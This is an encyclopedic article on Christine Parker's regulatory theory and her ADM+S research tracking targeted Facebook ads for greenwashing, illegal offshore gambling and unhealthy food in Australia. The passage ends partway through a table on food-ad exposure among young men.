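# Christine Parker's work on automated decision-making and the ADM+S Centre

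## Parker's regulatory theory and the path to Melbourne, to 2021

Christine Parker is an Australian legal scholar who studies how governments can make companies obey the law and answer to the people their business affects. She is a professor at Melbourne Law School and leads the University of Melbourne's branch of ADM+S, the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which the Australian Research Council (ARC) funds. Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make or help make decisions that people or organisations would otherwise make, such as which advertisement a person sees.

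Parker came to that subject after about two decades of work on business regulation, including competition law, corporate compliance departments, lawyers' ethics and food labelling. Her own centre, ADM+S (2026), credits her as a founder of the field of regulatory governance. Her later work on digital platforms draws on ideas from this earlier period.

### Career before the Centre

Parker studied arts and law at the University of Queensland and took a PhD at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Melbourne Law School's *Professor Christine Parker*, a staff profile, lists earlier posts at Griffith University, the University of New South Wales, ANU and Monash University, without dates. The author note to Parker and Nielsen (2006), *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, which she wrote with the Danish political scientist Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen, lists her as an ARC research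 fellow in Melbourne's law faculty. By the time of Parker and Nielsen (2011), *The Fels Effect*, she was a professor at Monash. An author biography in the Professional Standards Councils' *Meta-regulation* still places her at Monash and mentions a 2014 edition of a book. A profile from October 2016, *Parker, Christine. Professor* (2016), places her at Melbourne again, so she most likely returned between 2014 and 2016. The ADM+S grant followed in 2020. According to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Christine Parker*, she also became a fellow of the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia that year.

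Parker and Nielsen did much of the research for their 2006 article while on secondment to RegNet, the Regulatory Institutions Network at ANU, which also helped to fund it. A secondment is a loan from one's usual employer, so it does not show that Parker held a RegNet appointment, and the profiles that list her ANU post do not give a department. RegNet's intellectual influence on her is clearer. John Braithwaite, one of its founders, helped to set up the survey behind the article and commented on a draft. He also co-authored the theory that Parker spent much of her career extending and testing.

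### Responsive regulation

That theory is responsive regulation, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought the debate between advocates of strong state control of business and advocates of deregulation was stale, and that the useful question was how public and private regulation affect each other. They argued that a regulator should look at how well a firm is governing itself and choose its response accordingly.

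The theory depends on a view of why anyone complies. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, sorts the motives into economic, social and normative. A firm may comply because it fears detection and a fine, because it wants the respect of customers and peers, or because its managers believe that obeying the law is right. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that one firm can hold all of these motives at once, and that they can conflict. A regulator who only threatens may weaken the sense of duty, while one who only persuades encourages calculating firms to cheat.

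Their answer was the enforcement pyramid, an ordered set of responses. In Parker's version it has six levels, from the base up:

1. advice, persuasion and education
2. negotiation and settlement
3. notices, warning letters and administrative penalties
4. civil penalties
5. criminal prosecution
6. loss of the licence to operate

The regulator normally begins with dialogue, at the base of the pyramid, and presumes that the firm will cooperate. If the firm repairs the harm and reforms itself, the matter can end there. If dialogue fails, the regulator reluctantly imposes a mild punishment, and a harsher one only if that fails. Once the firm is willing to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid and forgives the earlier wrongdoing. Ayres and Braithwaite took the pattern from the game-theory strategy of tit for tat, which they describe as "provokable but forgiving".

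Parker gives two reasons why this order should work better than punishment or persuasion alone. First, a firm that cares only about money will find it cheaper to cooperate early than to face escalating sanctions, and once it is negotiating, it may respond to appeals to reputation and duty. Second, a penalty seems fairer when the firm has already refused an offer of dialogue than when it comes without warning, so it does less to weaken people's willingness to obey. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the less often an agency will need tough enforcement.

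They proposed a matching pyramid for regulatory strategy. It included what they called enforced self-regulation, a middle course between leaving an industry to regulate itself and commanding it in detail. Firms write their own rules, public authorities ratify them, and the state enforces them where the firm does not. They also insisted that responsiveness was an attitude and that no solution fits every case. That is sensible advice to a regulator, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failure in one setting can always be blamed on a poor choice of response.

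All of this brings regulators and companies close together, which can also lead to capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was tripartism, in which public interest groups join the negotiation as a third party. Parker treats this as the neglected half of the theory. Outside groups have practical value because they can appeal to motives that an agency cannot. Her example is a celebrity chef whose restaurants underpay staff. The workplace regulator may lack the people to audit every set of books, but employees and unions can expose the underpayment and press banks, investors and customers to withdraw support until the chef fixes the payroll. There is also a democratic reason to include these groups, since regulator and firm both use discretion over matters that affect other people, and those people should be able to contest the result.

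The article *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* questioned whether adding a third party would help. It argued that Ayres and Braithwaite had not taken seriously enough the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms were therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

### The Open Corporation

Parker studied the same relationship from inside the company. In *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) asked when corporate self-regulation is likely to be effective and how law could bring it under democratic control. The book drew on Parker's fieldwork in Europe, the United States and Australia.

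Spender's *Book Review* (2002), by an ANU corporate lawyer, sets out Parker's argument that it is too simple to picture the firm as an amoral calculator that obeys the law only when breaking it costs more. In Parker's view, firms also want legitimacy and respond to shame, some of their managers care about social responsibility for its own sake, and some compliance becomes so habitual that nobody considers the alternative. She did not conclude that companies could be left alone, and in *The potential for self-regulation* (2002), a chapter of the book, she divided the process into three phases (commitment, the acquisition of skills, and institutionalisation) and treated each as a decision point at which outsiders can change what the company does.

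In this phase, commitment has to come from top management, and it rarely comes without outside pressure. Parker's chapter *Motivating top-management commitment to self-regulation* (2002) found that senior managers most often attend to compliance when an actual or threatened publicity or litigation crisis forces them to. In *Cultivating self-regulation leadership* (2002), she reports that compliance managers told her a disaster at a parent company or close competitor could have the same effect.

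Companies often respond with a policy statement that includes no steps for carrying it out. In *Self-regulation methodology and social harmony* (2002), Parker describes how a company then acquires the skills to act, usually by setting up a compliance function. Its staff hope to harmonise profit with public values, which she says is often naive. They frequently have to choose between fighting the company's power structures, giving in to business pressure and leaving the role. Regulators can strengthen the position of compliance staff, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) did something like this in the 1990s. Parker and Nielsen recount that it helped to found a professional association for compliance staff and develop a national standard for compliance programmes, and argued in court that firms without a working programme should pay larger penalties.

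Institutionalisation means that responsibility becomes part of how the whole firm runs. In her chapter *The three strategies of ‘permeability’ in the open Corporation* (2002), Parker argues that companies should build on their employees' own values, make learning from failures part of routine management, and inform and consult the people they affect and let them challenge decisions. She wanted management to stay in charge but be permeable to a democracy outside the company, without the company becoming a democracy itself. For example, she proposed requiring companies above a certain size to adopt "access to justice plans", which would give real rights to people with legitimate complaints.

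The state's role in this is meta-regulation, the regulation of how companies regulate themselves. In *Meta-regulation* (2002), Parker argues that the law should force companies to evaluate their own controls and report on them, so that regulators can judge whether companies are meeting the real goals, such as safe workplaces or a cleaner environment, and not just whether they have good compliance manuals. She calls this the "triple loop".

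Spender recommended the book but found two of its proposals "a little dangerous". Parker wanted courts reviewing a company's access to justice plan to look mainly at procedure and send failures back for the company to fix. She also wanted to protect a company's evaluations of its own compliance from disclosure in litigation, which would presumably make companies less reluctant to look for problems. But Spender's criticism is strong because it applies Parker's own standard. A company is harder to contest if it can keep its self-criticism from a court and faces little judicial scrutiny of people's substantive rights.

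### What the survey evidence showed

Parker could test these ideas by studying the ACCC because it had pressed businesses to adopt compliance programmes since 1991. The project began with RegNet's support, and Melbourne Law School's *Related Projects* records that it continued from 2006 to 2011 with ARC funding. After 100 interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers, compliance advisers and business people, Parker and Nielsen sent a questionnaire to the 2,321 largest Australian businesses they could readily contact. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, 999 replied, a response rate of 43 per cent. Each completed form took an average of 29 telephone calls to obtain.

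Parker and Nielsen's first results gave little sign that companies would build serious controls of their own accord. They judged the compliance systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Firms tended to have ways of handling complaints but to neglect more active measures. Enforcement did make a difference. Firms that the ACCC had investigated even once had markedly fuller compliance systems, whether or not the regulator had forced them to adopt one. This fits the claim in *The Open Corporation* that commitment usually follows a shock from outside.

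Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested responsive regulation directly in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*. They noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, and they distinguished two readings of it. On the "tit for tat" reading, the regulator answers cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness. The "restorative justice" reading emphasizes repairing harm and restoring relationships. Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and counter-reactions over the course of an investigation.

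They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening in practice. Where it did occur, a small amount of evidence suggested that it changed firms' behaviour as predicted, but not their attitudes. For restorative justice, they found clearer evidence of an effect on attitudes but no evidence of the expected effect on behaviour. These findings support the theory only partially at best, because it predicts that one sequence of moves will change both. They do not refute it either, because regulators seldom use the strategy and there has been little opportunity to test it.

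The regulator's workload may explain part of the result. In the 2003–04 financial year, the ACCC received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, escalated 634 to investigation and took 20 to court. It could not impose fines itself. Few firms can have experienced the graduated exchange that the pyramid describes.

In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen used the same survey to ask how opinions of the regulator related to compliance. The title refers to Allan Fels, the ACCC's chair from 1995 to 2003, whose heavy use of the media had divided opinion. Some businesses saw the agency as threatening, others as unthreatening, and a minority as both strong and fair. Fear alone was associated with somewhat better compliance management. Firms that saw the agency as strong and fair did better on both management and attitudes, as responsive regulation predicts. Parker and Nielsen cautioned that a company's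 resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the regulator. A survey at one point in time also cannot easily show whether the opinion or the compliance came first, since a firm that already complies has less reason to think the regulator unfair. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a page on his own website, lists studies from 2016, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, as evidence that the approach is effective.

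### The charge of depoliticising, and ecological compliance

Another criticism concerns how negotiation affects the conflict between business and the public. Parker acknowledges in the 2021 chapter that many commentators see negotiated enforcement as an opening for corruption and capture. She cites Steve Tombs and David Whyte, who argued in a 2013 work on health and safety enforcement in the United Kingdom that responsive regulation tends to depoliticise substantive conflict. For instance, whether workers should have to bear a certain danger is a political question, but it can be reduced to a discussion between an inspector and a manager about the next reasonable step.

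Parker had already addressed a version of this criticism. According to the Professional Standards Councils, her 2007 chapter on meta-regulation considered the charge that meta-regulatory law lets businesses avoid the clash between self-interest and social values. She replied that law open to that charge does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation, which require real rights for customers, employees and communities. She conceded that meta-regulation, so defined, might have little to do with most of what governments and companies then called corporate social responsibility.

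By 2021 Parker had become more critical of how regulatory theory worked in practice. She wrote that responsive regulation and meta-regulation both assumed strong governments, a strong civil society and a credible threat to take away a company's licence, and that these were often missing. In her account, scholars and regulators had narrowed meta-regulation to an arrangement between one agency and one firm, with no democratic participation. The company submits its risk plan, the regulator approves it, and the regulator is left to "risk-manage" the company's own risk management. Parker still defended the original theory, in which outside groups take part. But her account supports a good deal of Tombs and Whyte's criticism, because regulators in practice left out the outside participation she had relied on as a safeguard.

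Parker's proposed remedy goes beyond restoring the missing groups. She and the criminologist Fiona Haines had developed the idea of ecological regulation, which holds that regulation should keep business activity within ecological limits while still responding to social and economic needs. Ecological compliance is the corresponding capacity of a business to be open to the living systems it depends on, as well as to law and society. Parker attributes climate disruption, species loss and the build-up of plastics largely to the way societies organise and govern profit-seeking business. A firm can obey every rule that applies to it and still belong to a market that overproduces. Law is part of the cause because it created and enforces the private property, companies and stock markets that market depends on.

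Parker therefore wanted scholars to examine whole markets, and the contests among companies, governments and campaigners that settle what counts as normal business. Much compliance research instead takes a rule and asks whether firms follow it. One example of these contests is the campaign to name the fossil fuel companies that have contributed most to global warming and to condemn their conduct as "ecocide". She and Haines thought the campaign might change what conduct was considered acceptable, even for firms that no regulator was pursuing.

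The 2021 chapter offers a direction for research more than a method of enforcement. It gives officials no practical steps comparable to the six levels of the pyramid, and Parker admits that scholars and policymakers are "only just beginning" to find ways of paying attention to ecology itself. Parker tried the approach in her own work on food. She asked who governs the caging of hens, how and to what effect, rather than only whether the law regulates it, and traced the consequences for the products on sale and for workers, local communities, animals and ecologies.

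## Joining the ADM+S Centre and making targeted ads visible, 2020 to 2024

The ADM+S Centre gave Parker colleagues who could build software for studying online business. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the Centre, which has branches at eight other Australian universities and is funded from 2020 to 2027, according to ADM+S's *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertisements revealed* (2024). Its researchers come from the humanities, social sciences and technology, and they work on news and media, transport, health and social services, according to Melbourne Law School's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*. Parker is one of the Centre's chief investigators and leads the Melbourne branch. In August 2026, as ADM+S reported, the University of Melbourne named her a Redmond Barry Distinguished Professor, one of its highest academic honours.

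Much of her work at the Centre concerns advertising. When a company runs a misleading ad on television or in a newspaper, a regulator, a journalist or a rival firm can see it and complain. On Facebook, an automated system chooses an ad for one person and shows it briefly, and usually nobody else knows what that person saw. In an example from ADM+S, someone who sees a job ad cannot tell whether the advertiser is showing it only to men, or only to people under 40, so illegal discrimination can go unnoticed. A regulator cannot take even the mildest step on the enforcement pyramid over an ad it never hears about, and the outside groups that Parker's theory relied on cannot contest it either.

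The advertiser may not know exactly who is seeing the ad, or why. In *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms*, Carah, Hayden and colleagues (2024) describe a change that began around 2013. Until then, advertisers mostly named the age, gender and location of the people they wanted to reach. Now an advertiser can upload a list of existing customers, and the platform looks for people who resemble them. The advertiser can also supply separate pictures, captions and buttons, and the platform learns which combinations work on which people. Carah and colleagues call this "tuned" advertising because the system keeps adjusting the ads and the audience to each other. Tuning also weakens rules about targeting. A platform can stop advertisers from selecting people by ethnicity, but a system that learns from behaviour may reach much the same group without using the category.

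### How the Australian Ad Observatory worked

The Centre responded with the Australian Ad Observatory, which asked Facebook users to donate copies of the ads in their feeds. Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and Mark Andrejevic of Monash University led it at first. Parker is not on the team list in ADM+S's *Participant Information for QUT Research Project* (2021). She later worked on the project's green claims study and contributed to *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024).

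Volunteers had to be adult Facebook users living in Australia. While installing a browser plugin, they agreed to take part and answered questions about their gender, age range, postcode, education and income. The project stored their answers under a computer-generated ID instead of their name. Whenever a volunteer scrolled through Facebook on that computer, the plugin copied posts labelled "Sponsored" and sent them to a central server, along with Facebook's explanation of why the person was seeing each ad. It ignored posts from friends. Volunteers could check what they had donated on a personal dashboard.

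Software then scanned the images for text and company logos, so researchers could find ads with uninformative captions. They could filter the collection by date, wording or advertiser, or by the age and gender of the people who saw the ads. For alcohol, where a few large companies dominate, the team searched for a list of known advertisers. They searched for green claims by keyword, since almost any business can make one. They needed both methods to find gambling ads.

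The first major use of the collection came before the 2022 federal election. The logo software picked out an ad that carried the logos of three registered parties and promoted a website without the disclosures that election rules require. Reporters at the ABC, the national broadcaster and a partner in the project, traced the website to a candidate for the One Nation party. After their coverage, the party disendorsed the candidate and the Australian Electoral Commission investigated.

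By the end of the first phase, the collection held 357,849 unique ads from more than 2,000 participants. ADM+S dates the ads from July 2021 to December 2023, although the public launch was in October 2021. The Centre gives a lower total on some of its other pages, of 328,107 ads from 1,909 people.

The researchers also counted observations, meaning each time a volunteer saw an ad. In the year to 6 December 2022, the plugin recorded 728,925 observations of 279,450 different ads, or about 2.6 for each ad. Angus and colleagues fitted a line to the figures for each advertiser:

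number of observers = 0.16 × number of observations + 2.15

For a large advertiser, this is about one viewer for every six observations. Angus and colleagues concluded that the same user saw an ad six times on average, but the equation covers all of an advertiser's ads together, so a person might have seen six different ads from the same advertiser.

### What the collection could not show

Many volunteers joined in April and May 2022 after coverage on the ABC and breakfast television. Like the ABC's online audience, they tended to be older, more educated and further to the left than the general population. The collection had too few observations from women under 45 and from some rural areas, and too many from men over 55. One volunteer supplied 25,788 ads, while more than half supplied 1,000 or fewer.

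Facebook's website caused other gaps. Facebook disguises ads in its page code to defeat ad blockers, and changes to that code also stopped or hampered the plugin around July 2022 and again between September and October. About a third of those who signed up could not donate anything, apparently because Facebook gave them a different version of the page.

The plugin worked only on Facebook in desktop and laptop browsers, so it missed Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and everything people saw on their phones. This probably left out a large part of the advertising young adults see. People under 18 could not take part.

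Even a better sample would not have shown the researchers how Facebook's targeting system worked. They could tell that one group received an ad more often than another, but not whether the advertiser had requested this or the software had learned to do it. Facebook's explanations helped only a little. They most often cited age, gender and location. The team also found 324,868 different interest labels, but nobody outside the company could check whether a label was the real reason for an ad.

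Meta's ad library lets anyone search the ads now running on Facebook and its other platforms, far more than 2,000 volunteers could collect. But when Carah and colleagues audited platforms' ad libraries, they found that ordinary ads disappeared from Meta's when the campaign ended and from Google's after 30 days. The libraries gave information about spending, reach and targeting only for political ads, and the targeting details were basic. Google listed ads under the parent company, so users could find ads for Baileys only by searching for its owner, Diageo. Snapchat and X archived only political ads, and TikTok had no public archive. Mozilla's *X's transparency tools 'an utter disappointment'* describes tests of a wider group of companies, which also found missing data and bugs.

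The Observatory kept ads after Meta's library had dropped them, and recorded what kinds of people had seen them. Carah and colleagues argue that even a complete library would direct attention to the wrong thing, because the harm may lie in the order and pace of the ads a person receives. They plotted the alcohol ads that two volunteers saw. One received them steadily and the other in two intense bursts, which a simple count would not show. This is a good reason to study sequences, but data from two volunteers cannot show that bursts are more harmful. A complete library with figures for reach would also show how many Australians saw a particular illegal ad, which the Observatory cannot do.

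### The green claims study

Parker's case study within the Observatory was about greenwashing, the practice of making a product or business seem better for the environment than it is. Her team worked with the Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), an independent think tank, to produce *Seeing Green* (Gupta, Bagnara and colleagues, 2023), which Parker co-authored.

The team took their search terms from regulators' warnings and from a CPRC survey that asked 2,000 Australians what green wording they had noticed. Angus and colleagues report that, after a trial with six keywords, the team searched for 27 terms and found 19,707 ads from 5,430 advertisers. They did not have time to read them all, so they kept only ads from the most frequently seen advertisers, who accounted for 70 per cent of observations. One researcher removed ads that used a keyword in an unrelated sense, such as an ad about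 a "sustainable career model", and another checked the removals. That left 8,963 ads from 482 advertisers, which volunteers had seen 30,420 times. The team then set aside non-commercial ads, including those from environmental groups and government departments, leaving ads that volunteers had seen 20,102 times.

In *Social media ads are littered with ‘green’ claims*, Parker (2023) summarised this as more than 8,000 ads that people saw more than 20,000 times. The two numbers do not quite cover the same set of ads, because the 8,963 ads appear to include the non-commercial ones. The selection also excluded thousands of small advertisers, so the results mainly describe businesses that advertise heavily.

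"Clean" was the most common term, with 2,482 impressions, followed by "green" (2,282) and "sustainable" (2,174). Variations on "recycled" and "recyclable" came next, then "bio". Gupta and colleagues found green claims in up to 40 commercial sectors, five of which accounted for more than 60 per cent of impressions.

| Sector | Share of impressions | Common kinds of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 19% | Carbon offsets and future environmental goals |
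| Household products | 14% | Recyclable or compostable products and packaging |
| Fashion | 12% | How the business made or sourced its clothes |
| Health and personal care | 11% | Refillable or compostable packaging |
| Travel | 7% | "Sustainable" trips, with photographs of nature |

Advertisers used "clean" to mean very different things, describing skincare in one ad and, in another, the technology that uses minerals from Australian mines. Some energy retailers called themselves "greener" without saying what they were greener than. The beauty retailer MECCA advertised "sustainable packaging" alongside pictures of its products, but the claim was about the boxes and materials it used to post orders. Many ads added leaf or Earth emojis, or the recycling symbol, sometimes with no information about whether the product could be recycled.

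Gupta and colleagues did not test whether any of these claims were true. Parker repeated this in her article, and wrote in her captions that the claims in the pictured ads "may well be true". The Centre was less careful in its July 2024 release, where it described a substantial number of the claims as "false, unsubstantiated or vague". The study does not support the word "false". It shows that vague green wording was common in the volunteers' feeds, but Gupta and colleagues did not count how many ads explained their terms or ask consumers how they understood those terms. Parker's larger worry is that such ads delay political action by making people think more is being done about climate change. This is plausible but was also not tested.

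The report proposed four reforms:

- The government should ban general terms such as "green" and "eco-friendly", or define them, unless the same ad explains the claim. A company could not simply call a product biodegradable, for example, but could say that its packaging breaks down in home compost within a month.
- The ACCC and the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), should be able to make these rules themselves. Existing law allows for information standards, but they can take years to produce.
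- Regulators should give businesses guidance on colours and images that imply an environmental benefit.
- Parliament should prohibit high-polluting industries from making green claims at all.

The evidence supports the first two fairly well, because a rule against unexplained terms does not require proof that each claim is false. The fourth needs a different argument, because it would prevent a fossil fuel company from advertising even a true and specific improvement. Parker defended it by arguing that the overall effect of such a business outweighs the improvement, which is close to her earlier view that a firm can follow every rule and still do ecological damage. *Seeing Green* leaves the government to decide which industries the ban should cover. That would be difficult in the energy sector, where the same company may sell both coal and wind power.

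### What regulators have done since

Greenwashing was already an enforcement priority for the ACCC and ASIC when the study appeared, and the ACCC issued its final guidance for businesses in December 2023. In August 2024 the Federal Court ordered the superannuation company Mercer to pay a penalty of A$11.3 million in an ASIC case. Mercer had told members that its "Sustainable Plus" investment options excluded certain industries, including gambling and alcohol, but the options held shares in companies from those industries. In April 2025 the court ordered Clorox Australia to pay a penalty of A$8.25 million in an ACCC case over GLAD rubbish bags. The company had advertised the bags as containing "ocean plastic", but the plastic came from communities in Indonesia up to 50 kilometres from the shore.

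Both cases were about specific statements that a court could check against the facts. It is much harder to prove that a word like "green" is false, and Gupta and colleagues noted that courts can find vague claims lawful even when they confuse consumers. Penalties like these therefore do little about the most common terms in the study.

Greenwashing enforcement has continued. Jeweller's *$1.2 Billion* (2026), a trade magazine article from June, reports that a new ACCC target, apparently the burger chain Grill'd, has renewed national discussion of greenwashing. Taylor's *How a carbon claim turned into an alleged greenwashing game* (2026) describes a private class action against the energy company AGL over its carbon-neutral claims.

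### Collecting ads from phones

The Observatory's first phase ended in March 2024. Parker is one of five co-leaders of the second phase, which aims to collect ads across several platforms and study groups of users more closely, according to ADM+S's *Australian Ad Observatory*. Its main tool is a phone app, the Mobile Observation of Advertising Toolkit (MOAT), which the team developed with the Australian Internet Observatory, a national research facility. The app takes screenshots of only the ads in Facebook, Instagram and TikTok feeds. Bruns (2025) notes in *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* that this gives participants more privacy than recording the whole screen.

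During the 2025 federal election, the researchers paid more than 100 people to install the app. They collected more than 22,000 ads, according to ADM+S's *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (2026). Bruns reports that 5 per cent of the ads on Facebook were political, compared with 2 per cent on Instagram and almost none on TikTok. Later that year, ADM+S's *Research seeking young Australians to take part in a digital advertising study* (2025) announced that the team was recruiting people aged 16 to 24 for ten days of collection that would also include YouTube. Parker and her colleagues have also used ads from 2025 alongside the older Facebook collection in a study of infant formula.

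The app covers phones and other platforms, which were the largest gaps in the first phase. But the new studies have been smaller and shorter, and the recruitment notice was open only to people with Android phones. Some volunteers ran the plugin for years, so it remains the better source for slow changes in what one person sees. In a January 2025 talk, *Improving the Observability of Platform-Based Advertising*, Parker presented the plugin, the app and data from the platforms' own libraries as three parts of one method.

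This monitoring depends on continued funding, and the ARC grant ends in 2027. In March 2026 a Senate committee on climate and energy misinformation recommended that the government explore ways to fund independent monitoring of platforms. The committee named the Australian Internet Observatory as one body that could do the monitoring, according to ADM+S's *Australian Internet Observatory central to information integrity on climate change* (2026).

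## Gambling and food ads: who should be responsible, 2023 to 2026

Parker's work on gambling and food ads dealt with who should be responsible for a harmful ad once researchers can see it. These cases were harder than those in the green claims study, where many of the ads came from companies that Australian regulators can easily reach, such as energy retailers. An offshore casino was running illegal ads that were difficult to stop, while fast food and confectionery companies were running legal ones. In both cases, Parker and her co-authors argued that the platform should share responsibility with the advertiser.

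### An offshore casino on Facebook

In July and August 2022, Facebook showed at least four of the Observatory's volunteers ads for BitStarz, an online casino that accepts Australian dollars and cryptocurrency. Parker, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues (2023) report in *Addressing the Accountability Gap* that they found the ads by searching the collection for words such as "casino", "slots" and "pokie" (Australian for "slot machine") and inspecting the results by hand. They then traced the companies behind the ads and compared them with a list of blocked gambling websites from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and online gambling.

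The search turned up four BitStarz ads. Their images included Australian flags, which online casinos often use to suggest official approval, and Facebook explained that it showed the ads to the volunteers because they were in Australia. Parker and colleagues called their findings preliminary. Four ads in a collection of hundreds of thousands cannot show how common illegal casino advertising is, but they do show that it could appear despite the law and Facebook's own checks.

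The Interactive Gambling Act 2001 bans companies from offering online casino games such as roulette, blackjack and slots for money to people physically in Australia. It also bans publishing ads for those services in Australia. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to A$10.3 million a day. ACMA had already found BitStarz in breach in 2021, sent it a formal warning, and put its website and seven near-copies on the blocked list, but the ads were still running the following year.

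The casino itself was hard to punish. Its parent company, Dama N.V., is based in Curaçao, a Dutch Caribbean island that permits online casinos, and had received 48 formal warnings from ACMA. Regulators in such places refuse to help countries where the gambling is illegal. Losing a licence, the most severe sanction in the enforcement pyramid, is also little threat to a company that never had an Australian one. ACMA's most effective tool is to ask internet providers to block a site. ACMA reports that about half of the operators then leave the Australian market, while most of the others set up copies at new addresses.

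Facebook was easier to find, but the law gave ACMA little power over it. ACMA could ask an internet provider to block the casino's website but could not ask Facebook to remove the casino's ad. It was also unclear whether Facebook had broken the law. Under the Act, a website publishes in Australia only if "a majority of persons who access the website" are likely to be physically in the country. Most of Facebook's users are elsewhere, though there is some doubt about whether it counts as one global website or several regional ones. ACMA accepted that the test might exclude Facebook, although the same ad on an Australian news site would clearly have been illegal.

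That left Meta, Facebook's owner, to apply its own policy, which requires gambling advertisers to show that their business is lawful wherever they want to advertise. Meta confirmed to the ABC that it had authorised this advertiser. Parker and colleagues considered the authorisation a failure of the policy, because the name BitStarz was prominent in the ads and Meta could have looked it up on ACMA's public list. Nobody outside Meta knows what evidence it received or whether anyone examined it. Parker's idea of meta-regulation was meant to prevent situations like this, where a company has a reasonable written policy that outsiders cannot test.

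Parker and colleagues wanted Parliament to repeal the majority test. A platform would then be liable for an illegal ad aimed at Australians if it could know and control who saw the ad. They also wanted platforms to keep a full public library of ads and to remove illegal ones quickly once they knew about them, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. In *The Facebook trick online gambling is using to target Australians*, Parker and Albarrán-Torres (2024) proposed that ACMA be able to order the removals.

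The liability rule is the most important of these proposals because making platforms liable from the moment of publication gives them a reason to check ads first. A removal order works only after somebody has noticed the ad and recognised it as illegal.

### What the gambling law changes in 2027

The casino ads were a small part of a larger argument about gambling advertising. In June 2023, a parliamentary committee led by the Labor MP Peta Murphy recommended a ban on all advertising for online gambling, in four phases over three years. The government announced a plan in April 2026 that fell short of that, as Reuters reported in *Australia hits gambling advertising, advocates say not hard enough* (2026). After the government and the opposition agreed on amendments, Parliament passed the law on 19 August, according to Senet's *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026). Its main provisions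 take effect on 1 January 2027.

Much of the law concerns betting companies with Australian licences. Platforms may show betting ads only to people who are logged in, are over 18 and have not opted out. The Australian Government calls this a "triple lock" (*Gambling reforms 2026 frequently asked questions*). The law also bans betting ads during live sport and the use of celebrities to promote betting, with exceptions for horse and greyhound racing. The law firm JWS (2026) advises that platforms that have not taken reasonable steps to comply will be liable for unlawful betting ads from third parties, and that each showing of an ad will count as a separate breach.

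The law also covers illegal offshore gambling. It bans social media services from publishing ads for illegal gambling services in Australia, with a maximum penalty of A$9.1 million for a company. ACMA will be able to order platforms to remove such ads within 24 hours, search engines to drop links and app stores to remove apps. Banks will have to prevent payments to illegal operators as far as they reasonably can.

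This gives Parker and her co-authors much of what they had asked for, and the removal orders close one of the gaps they found. It is less clear whether the majority test still applies. JWS describes the new ban as applying to publication "in Australia" and does not mention a repeal of the test. If the test remains, Meta could argue that the ban does not cover Facebook. A court might well reject that argument, since a ban aimed at social media would achieve little if it left out the largest services.

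ACMA will still have to find the ads. It can demand information and documents from platforms, and platforms that carry licensed betting ads must keep compliance records for at least 12 months. These measures provide much less than the public library Parker and colleagues wanted, and they do not help outside researchers find another case like BitStarz.

The law may also do little about the way betting ads reach adults. In June 2024 the Centre gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Meese, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues (2024), *ADM+S Submission to The Joint Select Committee on Social Media*. Parker was a contributing author, though contributors did not necessarily agree with every point. The submission reports that the vast majority of gambling ads in the Observatory's collection came from a few legal sports betting companies. Early results suggested that the ads arrived in bursts, often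 when a person first logged in, and might make up to 70 per cent of the ads at the start of a session. From 2027, television channels may show no more than three betting ads an hour during the day. JWS describes no similar limit for social media feeds, so adults who have not opted out could still see many betting ads in a short time.

In the Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026), officials said they expected platforms to use age assurance technology. Meese and colleagues had warned about one form of it, software that estimates age from a face. ADM+S researchers tested a leading model on 10,139 images and found that its accuracy varied with race and gender. It generally judged people over 26 to be younger than they were, sometimes by up to 40 years. For betting ads, that error is fairly harmless because the adult sees fewer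 of them. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is the greater concern, but the submission gives no rate for that error.

### Fast food ads and young men

Food advertising is a different problem because burgers, unlike offshore casinos, are legal to sell and advertise. In 2024 the Australian government proposed banning online marketing of unhealthy food, mainly to protect children. In *Unhealthy food advertising on social media*, Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025) used a year of Observatory data to ask whether a ban would also protect young adults, and whether it should cover brands as well as products. Parker was the study's senior author.

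Northcott and colleagues started with product categories rather than judging the food in each picture. They used the categories that official guidance says companies should not promote to children, including sugary drinks, confectionery, snacks, ice cream and unhealthy fast food meals. They then listed the brands and retailers with at least 1 per cent of the Australian market in those categories, added delivery companies such as Uber Eats, and searched for 79 names. After removing irrelevant results, they had 1,703 ads from 141 advertisers. Between December 2021 and December 2022, 367 volunteers saw these ads 5,995 times.

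Under this method, a McDonald's ad for coffee counts as unhealthy food advertising. This makes sense for studying a ban on brands, but it gives a higher total than counting only ads that show unhealthy food.

Fast food companies accounted for half of the times that volunteers saw these ads, and KFC and McDonald's alone for a quarter. Men, and especially young men, saw more than their share:

| Group | Share of all ads seen | Share of unhealthy food ads seen |
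|---|---|---|
| All men | 65% | 79% |
| Everyone aged 18–24 | 7% | 19% |
| Men aged 18–24 | 5% | 16% |

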